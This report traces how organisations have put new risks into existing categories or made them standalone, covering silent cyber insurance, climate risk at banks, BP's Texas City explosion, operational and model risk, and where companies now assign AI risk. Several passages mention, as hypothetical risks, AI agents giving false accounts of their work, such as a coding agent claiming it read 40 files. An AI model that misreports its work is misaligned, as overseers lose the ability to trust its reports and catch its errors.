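Lloyd's let underwriters include cyber cover in a fire policy as long as the policy said so, and did not require anyone to buy or sell a separate cyber policy. This is a useful compromise between adding a risk to an existing category and creating a new one, because the existing specialists keep the work but have to answer an explicit question about the new risk. A company could do something similar for AI by adding a question to every incident form about whether an AI system gave a false account of its work.

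The remedy is limited because an underwriter can answer the question by excluding the loss. It is better for the factory owner to know in advance that a fire caused by malicious software is uninsured than to find out afterwards, but the factory is no safer and the owner now bears the cost.

### Excluding generative AI

Insurers now have a similar problem with AI, which some call "silent AI". Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury, property damage and certain other harms such as defamation. The exclusions come from Verisk, which writes policy forms for much of the industry.

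The exclusions are optional, so their existence is poor evidence that insurers use them widely or that businesses have lost cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusions. This suggests that at least some insurers wanted the option in case claims increased.

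AI losses may also be too varied for the remedy insurers used for silent cyber. A chatbot might defame someone, a design tool might suggest a part that breaks, and a coding agent might expose customers' data. Lawyers and insurers already treat these as different kinds of harm, with different evidence and specialists. Putting them under "AI" could separate each loss from the people who know how to assess it.

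Lloyd's applied its cyber requirement to both yachts and livestock, so variety alone is not a convincing objection. A bigger difficulty is deciding when AI caused a loss. If hackers shut down a factory, investigators can usually find signs of the attack. But if an engineer used a chatbot to draft part of a design, then checked it and changed half of it, people could argue for years about whether the product's failure arose from generative AI. As more employees use these tools for ordinary work, a broad exclusion could remove much of the cover a business thought it had bought.

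The categories can also overlap. Under the definition that the British regulator and Lloyd's use, the leak of customers' claims in the insurance example would count as a cyber loss even though no attacker exposed the file. It would also be a loss involving generative AI. The company's liability policy might exclude the leak because an agent was involved while its cyber policy covered it, or both policies might exclude it. The outcome would depend on wording that different people had written for different purposes.

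A company could still learn something about its own use of AI from an exclusion. To know which losses are uninsured, managers would need to list where employees and agents use generative AI and what could go wrong in each place. Many companies probably don't have such a list, and a broker's questions at renewal might be the first reason to make one.

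## How climate risk was divided among existing categories

Insurers separated cyber losses from the rest of their business because they couldn't see what those losses added up to. Bank regulators considered whether climate risk needed similar treatment and decided that banks could manage it within their existing categories. Their reasoning is probably the best official case for handling a new risk this way.

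These regulators work together in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for banks but relies on its members to put them into practice. The Committee's *Climate-related risk drivers and their transmission channels* (2021) reviews research on how climate change could cost banks money. The Committee found no evidence that banks needed an additional risk category for climate change.

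### How a storm becomes a bank's loss

The Committee treats climate change as a source of risk drivers, causes that act through existing risk categories. Physical drivers are changes in weather and climate, such as floods and rising seas. Transition drivers come from the move to a low-carbon economy and include carbon taxes, cheaper electric cars and changes in what investors want to own.

A transmission channel is the chain of causes that leads from a climate driver to a bank's loss. Microeconomic channels run through the bank itself or through a particular borrower or investment. For example, a carbon tax might reduce a coal company's profits until it can't repay its loan. Macroeconomic channels run through the whole economy. For example, hotter summers might make workers less productive and slow growth, so that many borrowers struggle to repay their loans at the same time.

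One driver can affect several categories. After a flood, some families may stop paying their mortgages (credit risk), bonds from local companies may lose value (market risk), and customers may withdraw savings to pay for repairs (liquidity risk). The flood may also close the bank's own offices (operational risk). The Committee also considered reputational risk.

A separate climate category would overlap with all of these existing ones. The same unpaid mortgage might appear in the accounts twice, or a climate team with less experience than the credit staff might judge mortgages.

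The Basel Committee's evidence is weaker than its conclusion suggests. The Committee acknowledged that few researchers had traced climate drivers through to their effects on banks, and that banks had not yet suffered material losses from the transition. It also sorted its examples under the existing headings, so it could easily have missed something that fitted none of them, just as the students shown an incomplete fault tree missed what had been left out.

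But the Committee asked only how climate change could cause financial losses at banks, and almost any such loss has to come through a loan, an investment, the bank's funding or its operations. Industry participants and several national supervisors had reached the same view.

### A flood and a mortgage

Banks often estimate the average loss on a loan with a simple formula:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

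The probability of default is the chance that the borrower stops paying. Exposure is the amount the borrower owes, and loss given default is the share of that amount the bank would not recover.

In this invented example, a family borrows $320,000 to buy a $400,000 house beside a river. The chance that they default within a year is 1%. If they do, the bank sells the house, and legal fees, delays and discounts take a quarter of the price. The bank recovers $300,000 and loses $20,000, or 6.25% of the loan. Its expected loss for the year is 1% of $20,000, which is $200.

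Then the river floods, and the family has no flood insurance. They miss work and pay for repairs, so their chance of default doubles to 2%. The Committee calls this an income effect. The house also loses a fifth of its value, which is a wealth effect. A drop that large is realistic. A study by Ortega and Taspinar, which the Committee cites, found that prices in flooded New York neighborhoods fell by nearly 20% after Hurricane Sandy. Three years later, they were still 10% below prices in neighborhoods that had not flooded.

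| | Before the flood | After the flood | After the flood, with a smaller loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| House value | $400,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Exposure | $320,000 | $320,000 | $240,000 |
| Probability of default in a year | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Amount recovered in a forced sale | $300,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Loss given default | 6.25% | 25% | 0% |
| Expected loss | $200 | $1,600 | $0 |

The flood makes the bank's expected loss eight times as large, and the bank can calculate this without a separate climate risk category. Its credit staff already have the formula, the loan records and the authority to change the terms of new loans.

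Banks can apply existing rules to climate risk immediately. They must already value a property conservatively when they compare its value with the size of the loan. The Basel Committee's *Frequently asked questions on climate-related financial risks* (2022) explains that banks should therefore check whether the market price reflects possible weather damage. The Committee described this as an interpretation of the existing standard, not a change to it. A new climate standard would probably have taken years to negotiate.

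### What the bank's figure leaves out

The formula measures only the bank's loss. Suppose climate change raises the yearly chance of this flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 25. The bank's expected loss for the coming year then rises from $214 to $256. The bank could cover the extra $42 by raising the interest rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The family's expected loss on the house's price rises by $2,400 a year, not counting repairs. If the bank counted several years of higher risk after each flood, its expected loss would be larger, but still far below the family's.

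The bigger problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that the bank can reduce its expected loss to zero without reducing the damage to the house. If it lends $240,000 instead of $320,000, a forced sale after the flood would repay the whole loan. The family also has to find another $80,000 to buy the house, or leave it to a richer buyer. The Basel Committee's *Climate-related financial risks* (2026) includes lower limits on loans relative to property values among its suggested remedies. These limits are sensible for a bank, but they don't reduce the risk of a flood.

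Another suggested remedy is to make shorter loans, which shows how a bank can overlook a loss because it comes too late. The Committee's 2021 review cites a Zillow forecast that frequent flooding would affect about $0.5 trillion of US homes by 2050 and $1.75 trillion by 2100. Most of that increase would come after a 30-year mortgage issued in 2021 had nearly run out. Banks could still suffer losses before the flooding happens, because future buyers will also need mortgages and home prices could fall early. But banks traditionally plan their capital only two or three years ahead, and a lender can expect to stop lending in a district before the worst floods.

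Past data are also a poor guide to unprecedented events. Banks usually estimate defaults and recoveries from earlier loans, but the Committee warned that "very little reliance can be placed upon historical experience" in judging the size of climate changes. It also expected tipping points, beyond which a system changes abruptly and may not change back. Banks can explore these possibilities with scenario analysis, in which they assume a particular future and calculate its effect on their loans. This is better than assuming that the next 30 years will resemble the last 30, but it covers only the scenarios that someone has thought of.

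A bank can underestimate how much it would lose in a flood even if its estimate of the average loss is accurate. If it has 1,000 of these mortgages along the same river, a flood raises its expected loss from $200,000 to $1.6 million, because all the houses flood together. Banks hold capital for bad years like this, and credit staff can limit lending in one area, but only if someone adds up the loans by location.

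The Committee's guidance deals with some of these weaknesses. Under it, banks should consider several time horizons, collect climate data from across the group, watch for concentrations in particular regions and industries, and assign climate responsibilities throughout the three lines. A bank may create a dedicated climate unit but doesn't have to. This resembles the Lloyd's approach to cyber risk, in which existing specialists kept the work but had to answer a new question about it.

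The bank's figure would leave out the family's loss even if the data were better. Bank supervisors can reasonably reply that their job is to keep banks sound and that other authorities are responsible for flood defenses. But it would be a mistake to treat the bank's figure as a measure of how dangerous the river is.

### Five companies in Australia

Supervisors can tell banks to look further ahead, but most other companies have had more freedom to decide what climate change means for them. *We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (2018) summarizes Wright and Nyberg's study of five large companies operating in Australia from 2005 to 2015. The companies worked in banking, manufacturing, insurance, media and energy, and all had publicly presented themselves as leaders on climate change.

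The researchers found the same three phases in each industry. In the first, which they call framing, senior executives described climate change as a strategic business issue. The executives talked about innovation, opportunity and results that would benefit everyone, and avoided words such as "regulation" and "sacrifice". One manager rejected what he called "the false choice between great economics and the environment."

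In the second phase, localizing, managers turned these statements into projects. They saved energy, sold "green" products and tried to change the company's culture. To justify the work, they measured its business benefits, including lower energy bills, sales of the new products and employee satisfaction. Some also used an internal carbon price.

In the third phase, normalizing, the companies cut back their climate work as criticism from shareholders, politicians, journalists and other managers continued. Some had new chief executives who wanted to return to basics. Others saw new opportunities in fossil fuels, or moved climate projects into vaguer programs for "sustainability" and "resilience". A senior manager at an insurance company said the work had been nice to have in good times, but in hard times "We get back to core stuff."

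This supports the prediction that a company comes to describe a new risk in terms of what it already measures. The early measures helped climate staff win support, much as ethics staff at technology companies won over product teams by promising better products. The same measures also gave executives a reason to stop when the business benefits shrank. Managers who defend a project by the money it saves will have trouble defending it after it stops saving money, even if the original problem has become worse.

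The companies' executives had mostly treated climate change as an opportunity, while the Basel Committee treated it as a cause of losses for banks. A company can give up an opportunity more easily than a bank can ignore a growing number of unpaid loans. The study is therefore stronger evidence about treating a problem as part of business strategy than about treating it as part of credit risk.

The study also has no comparison group. Wright and Nyberg chose companies that had made ambitious public promises, so there was plenty of room for decline. Australian politicians also repealed some of the laws that had made action on emissions profitable during the decade. A company with an independent climate department might have cut back just as much. Wright and Nyberg conclude that governments need mandatory limits on fossil fuels, which may be right, but five cases can't show how well such limits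 would work.

### Making companies publish their emissions

While these companies were moving climate work back into ordinary business, investors and regulators were asking for separate information about it. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, set up by an international body of financial regulators, recommended that companies report on climate under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The International Sustainability Standards Board built on these recommendations in a 2023 standard, which countries can make compulsory.

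The Task Force asked companies to explain how they had integrated climate risk into their overall risk management, not to manage it separately. Companies could therefore handle climate risk within their existing categories while reporting on it separately to investors. Those reports could include figures for greenhouse gas emissions, which measure a company's effect on others rather than its own expected losses.

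There is some evidence that publishing this figure changes behavior. Since 2013 the UK has required its listed companies to report greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared companies covered by the rule with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, before and after the rule began. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins, a measure of profit after the direct costs of production.

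The emissions data came from plants in the European Union's carbon trading system, which already had to measure and report their emissions. The rule therefore made companies add up figures they already had and disclose the total to their investors. This didn't require a new department, so measuring a risk separately may sometimes matter more than assigning it to a separate owner.

An 8% difference is meaningful but modest, and it comes from one country. Other changes in the UK might explain part of it, although the comparison with European companies reduces that concern. The trading system also caps total emissions, so other polluters may have used some of the permits the UK companies no longer needed. Emissions are also unusually easy to count. Investors would learn much less from a published total of "AI incidents" if each company chose its own definition.

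### The banks' objection

In 2023 the Basel Committee proposed separate climate disclosures for banks. They would have become part of Pillar 3, the section of its rules on what banks publish about their risks and capital. Two groups representing large US banks, the Bank Policy Institute and Financial Services Forum (2024), objected that the proposal treated climate as "a standalone risk type" after the Committee had concluded it wasn't one.

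The groups argued that existing disclosures might already include the risk. If floods make mortgages riskier, the bank's credit risk figures should reflect that. Banks do not publish separate strategies for pandemics or recessions under Pillar 3, although these also affect several categories. The groups also thought that many climate effects would be too small to report. In the flood example, an extra $42 a year on a $320,000 loan seems to support them, but the total effect could be large enough to report if the bank has thousands of loans beside the same river.

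One of their objections was to financed emissions, the emissions of the companies that a bank lends to. They said the total had no connection with the bank's ultimate financial risk. A bank might lend to a large polluter for three months and be repaid long before any carbon tax takes effect. Investors who treat the total as a measure of the bank's safety could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

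This is a good argument against using emissions to judge a bank's capital. In making it, the two groups also admitted unusually clearly that a bank's risk differs from the harm it helps to finance. Anyone assessing that harm needs the figure the banks wanted to leave out. The groups accepted that many investors and customers cared about such figures, and said they objected only to putting them in Pillar 3.

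The Committee had said in the proposal that its existing rules did not provide "distinct or comparable information" about how climate drivers could affect banks. A bank can, without contradiction, manage a risk within existing categories and report it separately. A credit-risk figure may include every loss from flooding, but an outsider can't tell how much of it comes from floods, or whether the bank considered floods at all.

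The banks had an interest in avoiding the cost of new reports, but they were right that some of the proposed figures were crude. For example, a total for loans in flood-prone areas doesn't distinguish a house on stilts from one with a basement. The two groups had asked the Committee to exclude or modify the figure, but its crudeness is a reason to improve it.

### What regulators kept and dropped

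By the time the Committee finished its disclosure rules, the US government had turned against them. In May 2025 the central bankers and supervisors who oversee the Committee decided to make the disclosures voluntary and prioritize research on extreme weather. They rejected a proposal to dissolve the Committee's climate task force, according to unnamed sources cited in American Banker's *Basel Committee resists US pressure to downplay climate risk*. Experts quoted in Inside Climate News' *Policy Experts Fear Laxer Climate Rules Could Leave U.S. Markets Open* called the voluntary approach a retreat from binding rules.

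The Basel Committee published the voluntary framework in June. It still includes a breakdown of mortgages by the energy efficiency of the homes, according to Linklaters' *Basel Committee publishes international voluntary climate risk disclosure framework*. The US banks had asked the Committee to remove or change this breakdown, but they can now choose not to publish it. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Out With a Whimper* (2025), expected the framework to have a minor effect at best in the United States and Europe.

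US regulators went further and withdrew their climate principles. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had issued the principles in 2023 for financial institutions with more than $100 billion in assets. The OCC ended its participation in March 2025, and all three agencies withdrew the principles that October.

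In *Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions*, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC explained that they considered separate climate principles unnecessary because existing standards already require banks to manage all material risks, including emerging ones. They were also concerned that the principles could distract banks from other risks.

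The climate-related principles for large banks never made climate a separate risk category. RegReport's *OCC reverses course on climate-related principles; large banks no longer must follow* (2025) quotes the agencies' original explanation that banks could address climate within credit, market, liquidity, operational and legal risk. The agencies therefore used the argument that climate fits within existing categories to justify both issuing the principles and withdrawing them.

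Bloomberg Government's *Fed, FDIC Withdraw Climate-Related Financial Risk Standards* (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed pressure from President Trump and Republican lawmakers, who thought climate had too much influence on financial regulation. This timing suggests that the agencies' view of risk categories wasn't the main reason. Critics called the withdrawal politically motivated, according to Green Central Banking's *US banking regulators withdraw climate risk principles* (2025). The agencies' notice neither requires nor forbids banks to consider any particular risk, so banks can continue their work on climate risk.

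In February 2026, the Basel Committee published a draft of its *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* for consultation. The draft cut the committee's guidance by about 75%, mostly by removing old or repeated material, but kept all 18 climate principles. This is a modest sign of support for the principles, because the committee also warned that some draft chapters might not match every member's current views.

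The UK asked more of banks and insurers by requiring them to fold climate risk into their existing governance. The new requirements came into force on June 3, 2026. A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Finance* says they oblige companies to "truly embed climate-related risk into broader governance" and not view it in isolation. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the European Central Bank had made managing climate risk a key priority. *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026) describes a guide that proposes going further by having banks hold extra capital against climate losses.

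### Durable or easy to drop?

UK and US regulators both placed climate risk within existing categories, but the UK regulators strengthened their requirements while the US regulators withdrew theirs. Political support therefore seems to explain more of the difference than the categories do. A standalone category might not have survived in the United States either. In the Basel Committee's work, the separate disclosures were the closest thing to a standalone category, and they were the part that became voluntary.

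Folding climate risk into existing categories seems to make a retreat less noticeable. If a regulator abolishes a separate climate category, everyone can see it. The US agencies could withdraw their principles and still plausibly say that banks were responsible for every material risk. Nobody outside a bank can easily check whether its credit staff still consider floods, particularly if the bank publishes no separate figures.

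Climate work is probably most likely to last when it has become part of an ordinary decision. If a mortgage application includes a flood-map check that changes the size of the loan, credit staff have little reason to remove the check when a regulator loses interest. A yearly climate analysis that never affects a loan would be much easier to cancel. Unfortunately, the checks that survive will mostly be those that protect the bank. Someone outside the credit department would still need to ask about borrowers' losses and emissions from the companies the bank finances.

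## Which structures kept other risks separate

Bank regulators kept climate risk inside existing categories, but several other risks have become categories of their own, including process safety in oil refining and operational risk and model risk in banking. Detailed records exist of what made each of these three a separate category and what went wrong afterwards.

### The explosion at Texas City

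Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous materials. Personal safety covers accidents such as falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. BP's personal injury rates had been improving for years when, on March 23, 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, an independent federal agency, urged BP to commission an outside review. BP set up and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and examined all five of BP's US refineries. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was sound (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

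The usual injury rate is easy to calculate:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 employees work in a year. In this invented example, a refinery's 2,000 employees work 4 million hours a year and suffer 40 injuries, a rate of 2. Managers then improve driver training and put guards on machines, and the rate falls to 1. Meanwhile, corroded pipes raise the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50.

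In 49 years out of 50, nothing explodes and the managers see only the improvement. Even if they averaged the rate over centuries, an explosion that injured 170 people would raise the average by only about 0.17. The refinery is now 20 times as likely to explode, but by this measure it has become twice as safe.

The panel thought the two kinds of accident were related, since both mostly come from weaknesses in a plant's safety systems. But the systems that prevent them differ. Workers can often protect themselves from a fall, while preventing an explosion depends on engineers to design the plant well, inspect the pipes and test the relief valves.

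### What BP knew and did not use

BP had better evidence than the injury rate. Texas City reported 399 leaks and other losses of containment in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, when it also had 1,788 overdue equipment inspections. Some of the increase in leaks could reflect more careful reporting, but the panel thought BP's system probably led staff to report too few incidents. A count of injuries or losses would miss a leak that doesn't ignite, just as it would miss an AI agent's false report that harms nobody.

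Process safety was already formally a separate category. A federal standard with 14 elements covered it, and BP had its own process safety rules and many specialists. But BP's refining business had no senior leader dedicated to process safety, and managers' performance contracts did not include leak and inspection figures.

In 2003 BP's safety staff told a committee of the board that they would start monitoring and reporting leaks and overdue inspections. The following year's report to the committee covered neither. Below the board, managers combined data from several refineries as they passed it up, which made it harder for executives to notice trends at any one refinery.

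After three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, BP told the British safety regulator that an improving injury figure could "provide a false sense of security". But BP was still relying on the same measure at the time of Texas City, five years later.

The panel's audit findings support the prediction that people come to treat evidence of a procedure as evidence of a good result. BP's auditors concentrated on whether the legally required systems were in place and do not seem to have checked whether those systems were making the refineries safer.

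Relying on injury rates was understandable. Federal rules required companies to record injuries, the figures made refineries easy to compare, and the industry had no agreed measure of process safety. The panel thought other companies had the same weakness. But its members, like the investigators of the Equifax breach, were judging with hindsight.

### Counting leaks and late inspections

By the time the panel reported, BP's head office was monitoring six process safety figures. Three were leading indicators, meant to warn before an accident: overdue inspections and tests, completed assessments of major accident risks, and how many of the resulting recommendations staff had dealt with. The other three were lagging indicators, which count failures after they happen: uncontrolled releases, major incidents, and incidents that could easily have become major.

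The new figures also had problems. BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, counted every point where a pipe's thickness measurement was overdue. The one in Carson, California, counted whole piping systems, each of which could include hundreds of points. The refinery at Cherry Point, Washington, reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found vessels and pipes there that were overdue for inspection.

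Texas City reported 133 overdue inspections in 2005, down from 1,788 the year before. The drop is encouraging, but BP also put a lot of money and staff into safety after the explosion, so the measure can't account for the whole drop.

The panel wanted BP to develop a common set of indicators with regulators, unions and the rest of the industry. It also recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years and report publicly on progress. According to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the agency asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. The US Department of Energy (2007) shared the panel's findings with its own facilities.

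In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published industry-wide refinery indicators that rank leaks by severity and track earlier signs of weakness. That April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, killed 11 people. Because the explosion happened on a rig rather than at a refinery, it is weak evidence of whether the indicators worked, but it suggests that a company can adopt better measures in one business and still have a catastrophe in another.

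### How operational risk stopped being a leftover

Banks have long faced fraud, computer failures and lawsuits, but for years they treated these as the risks left over after credit risk and market risk. *The Invention of Operational Risk* (Power, 2003) describes how these risks became a category with its own rules and specialists.

The Basel Committee defined operational risk as the risk of losses from external events or from failures of processes, people and systems, and excluded strategic and reputational risk. The definition was contentious because it affected who would be blamed. A bank can hold technical staff responsible for a payment error, but a trader who hides huge losses raises questions about senior management. A broader definition also covers more departments, whose heads may resent the intrusion.

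Regulators were already reconsidering their rules when one trader, Nick Leeson, ruined the British bank Barings in 1995. The collapse gave them a memorable example. Power thinks the usual explanation, that Barings led to the operational risk category, is partly a story people told later. Only two of ten large banks sampled mentioned operational risk in their annual reports before 1998. The case therefore only partly supports the prediction that a standalone category follows a large loss.

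Banks have to hold capital to absorb losses, and after defining operational risk, the Committee proposed a separate capital charge for it. The Committee began with a benchmark of 20% of a bank's existing minimum capital and later reduced this to 12%. For a bank with a minimum of $8 billion, the charge would have fallen from $1.6 billion to $960 million. Either amount is large enough to give a chief executive a reason to care about operational risks such as payment errors.

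Banks began to reorganize well before they had to pay. In a 1998 survey by the Committee, half of the banks had an operational risk manager who was independent of the business units. Conferences and a weekly newsletter followed, and people began to talk about an operational risk profession. Internal auditors, who had had little status in banks, gained influence, and lawyers began to present some of their work as managing "legal risk".

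### The trouble with loss data

To calculate the capital charge from experience, banks needed records of past losses, but the losses that could destroy a bank are rare. British banks set up a shared database to pool their records. But banks worried about confidentiality, and an industry average is of little use for judging whether a particular bank has good controls.

Power found some evidence that banks were concentrating on losses they could count, such as card fraud, although people had justified the category with disasters like the collapse of Barings. This resembles the prediction that a department reduces a risk to what it already measures, but it happened inside a new category. The work was still useful because small losses can add up, but it was not the work that Barings had seemed to call for.

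The charge also gave managers a reason to hide problems. If reporting a loss increases the capital a unit must pay for, the unit may not report it, or may describe it as a credit or market loss. In-house lawyers have no such reason, and near misses may even make their work look more important. If a company charged engineering teams for each false report by an AI agent, the teams would probably disclose fewer of them, whether or not the agents had improved.

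Power wrote before the rules took effect, so the paper can't show whether they reduced losses. It quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's suspicion that the charge was partly a "smokescreen" to replace capital that banks would save under other new rules. The Committee later kept the category but required banks to calculate the charge with a standard formula instead of their own models.

### Model risk and independent checkers

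Banks make many decisions using models, such as formulas that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Model risk is the chance of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. US regulators published guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued much broader guidance, which the FDIC adopted in 2017.

The 2011 guidance called for people independent of a model's builders to validate it by checking whether its theory made sense, monitoring its performance, and comparing its estimates with outcomes. At the bank in the flood example, a validator might have asked whether default rates from dry years still applied to houses beside the river.

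Under this structure, the model risk category lasts because the company assigns some employees to question other employees' work. They have to keep doing so even when nothing has gone wrong, which is when most companies lose interest. The structure does not require a single figure for total model risk.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports, however, that the guidance led to substantial spending on regular validation, documentation and new organizational structures. Banks and the OCC also came to think that people were applying it more rigidly than regulators had intended, especially at small banks. Yearly validation can become a routine exercise in filling in boxes.

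The agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* notes that the new version keeps the three parts of validation but is more flexible about organizational independence. That flexibility may suit a small bank with three analysts, but independence had made the category distinctive.

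### Does model risk cover generative AI?

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies called novel and rapidly evolving. Even without this exclusion, many uses of AI would fit the guidance poorly because it defines a model as a complex method that produces quantitative estimates. For example, a coding agent's claim that it read 40 files is not a quantitative estimate.

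The agencies said they would request information about banks' use of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. Banks could not wait for it, and *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes them as racing to understand the risks of the new systems. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticized regulators for leaving bankers to sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves.

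Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, was more relaxed, arguing that examiners could use their existing tools. The OCC took a similar view in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued on November 4 and titled after the Trump administration's name for AI. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and says banks should manage its effects within categories such as operational, compliance and credit risk. Operational risk, itself once a category for leftover risks, is now an established category that takes in new ones.

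The framework adds to existing rules. Its 16 components include testing, human oversight and performance monitoring, and it suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may need closer supervision than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A company using ordinary software categories might easily supervise the sophisticated model more closely instead.

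Banks don't have to set a separate limit for AI risk or add up their exposure to it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the OCC's framework creates no new supervisory expectations for banks. A bank could therefore lose track of how many false reports its agents had made, much as insurers lost track of silent cyber risk.

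### Comparing the structures

The table compares eight structures, using these cases and the earlier ones on cyber, privacy and climate risk. Reliable cost figures are scarce, so most entries in the last column describe the kind of cost rather than its size.

| Structure | Which cases had it | What it changed | How it failed | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or official definition | Process safety, operational risk, model risk, cyber | Gave companies and regulators a common subject | BP's auditors checked for required systems more than for results; the definition of a model leaves out generative AI | Long negotiations and paperwork |
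| Named officer | Cyber and operational risk; BP's refining business had no dedicated senior leader for process safety | Made one person answerable | Equifax's security chief had no authority over IT staff | Salaries, a specialist team and some loss of authority for other managers |
| Reporting line to the board | Cyber, silent cyber, process safety | Gave specialists a way past their managers | BP's 2003 figures never appeared in the next report | Directors' time and, at BP, the recommended outside monitor |
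| Separate measure | Process safety, operational risk, company emissions | Revealed problems that older figures missed | Refineries counted differently; banks counted what was easy to count | Data collection and checking |
| Separate disclosure | Cyber and climate; the panel recommended it for process safety | UK companies that had to publish their emissions cut them by about 8% relative to others | Cyber disclosures became very similar | Legal work and possible help to attackers |
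| Money at stake | Operational risk, silent cyber | Got the attention of senior managers | Gave business units a reason to hide or relabel losses | Capital that banks could not use elsewhere, or lost insurance cover |
| Shared incident data | Operational risk | Gave banks more examples of rare losses | Banks feared disclosure, and other banks' losses were a poor guide to their own | Some loss of confidentiality |
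| Profession | Cyber, privacy, operational risk, model risk | Created people whose careers depended on the subject | Specialists may exaggerate the risk or prefer familiar methods | Training, salaries and disputes over territory |

Naming an officer does little if the officer has no authority, as at Equifax. BP's senior managers did not act on 607 leaks, even though the company had a federal process safety standard to follow, many specialists and the right data.

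Charging departments for incidents is better at getting their attention, but it can make the incident data less reliable. Companies could reduce this problem by separating the people who count incidents from the people who pay for them, roughly as the British airline in Macrae's study did. A bank could similarly charge a department for weak controls but not for reporting a near miss, although someone would then have to judge whether the controls were weak.

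Adding structures can also do harm. The panel found that BP's head office had ordered so many well-meant programs that they overloaded refinery staff and may have made process safety worse. A company that responds to AI with a new officer, a committee, a quarterly report and a training course could easily make the same mistake, especially if the work falls on the engineers who should be checking the agents.

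### Categories that faded

All three of these categories survived, which makes them a biased sample. If many other categories had the same structures and disappeared, the structures may have done little to keep these three separate.

US bank regulators recently abandoned reputation risk as a category. They announced in March 2025 that they would stop examining banks for it, and made this a final rule in April 2026. In June they reissued 15 guidance documents without the term, according to RegAlert (2026) and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk* (2026). The documents covered subjects as different as subprime lending, cyber risk and the financial exploitation of elderly people.

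Critics had complained that examiners used reputation risk to press banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers. The category had an official label and a place in examinations, but no capital charge and no agreed way to measure it. The lack of an agreed measure probably strengthened the critics' case, because a bank could not easily prove an examiner wrong. Politics mattered too, since the same agencies had withdrawn their climate principles a few months earlier. Banks can still manage their reputations, and most surely will.

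The year 2000 computer problem faded for a better reason: companies finished the work. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and companies feared they would fail on January 1, 2000. Large companies appointed managers and set budgets for the problem, and US regulators told public companies what to disclose about it. Companies closed the offices handling the problem soon after the date passed. A category with several of the structures in the table can therefore disappear even though it succeeded.

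Categories can also shrink without disappearing. BP dropped leak and inspection figures from its board reporting within a year of promising to include them, and outsiders learned this only because 15 people died and a panel then read the documents. Banks still have model risk validators, but the guidance on model risk became less demanding in 2026 and left out the technology that banks were most uncertain about.

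These cases weakly suggest that a category lasts longer when it has its own measure and a financial requirement such as a capital charge. Operational risk had both, and reputation risk had neither. But banks can count losses from fraud and payment errors, so building a measure and a capital charge around them was fairly easy. A risk that is hard to count may not get these structures, and may also fade for that reason. In that case, copying the structures for AI would help less than the comparison implies.

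A fairer test would list every risk category that regulators and large companies created in a given decade, then check which ones still had staff and figures 20 years later. Categories that failed early would be hardest to find because they would have left the fewest records.

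## Where large companies put AI risk

Surveys and company filings now show roughly who handles AI risk at large companies and what those companies call it. Most of the evidence concerns companies that buy and use AI, and none of it tracks individual incidents, so it can help identify who is officially responsible for AI risk but not what they do when an agent misreports its work.

### Privacy departments take on AI

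According to the IAPP's salary and jobs report for 2025–26, 68% of privacy professionals have taken on responsibilities for AI governance, which means setting rules for a company's use of AI and checking that people follow them. In an IAPP opinion article, *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, Troester-Falk uses the figure to argue that privacy staff were already doing much of this work.

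The IAPP's respondents tend to work in privacy. The 68% is a share of these professionals, not of companies, and it doesn't measure how many of them lead the work. A survey of CISOs might find that most of them had also taken on AI work, and both results could be true of the same companies.

The argument for giving AI risk to privacy staff is fairly convincing. Long before companies talked about AI governance, privacy staff were assessing suppliers, documenting decisions, and asking whether a company could reuse data collected for another purpose. They also examined whether automated decisions treated some groups unfairly. A company that creates a new AI department may spend a year rebuilding forms and procedures it already has.

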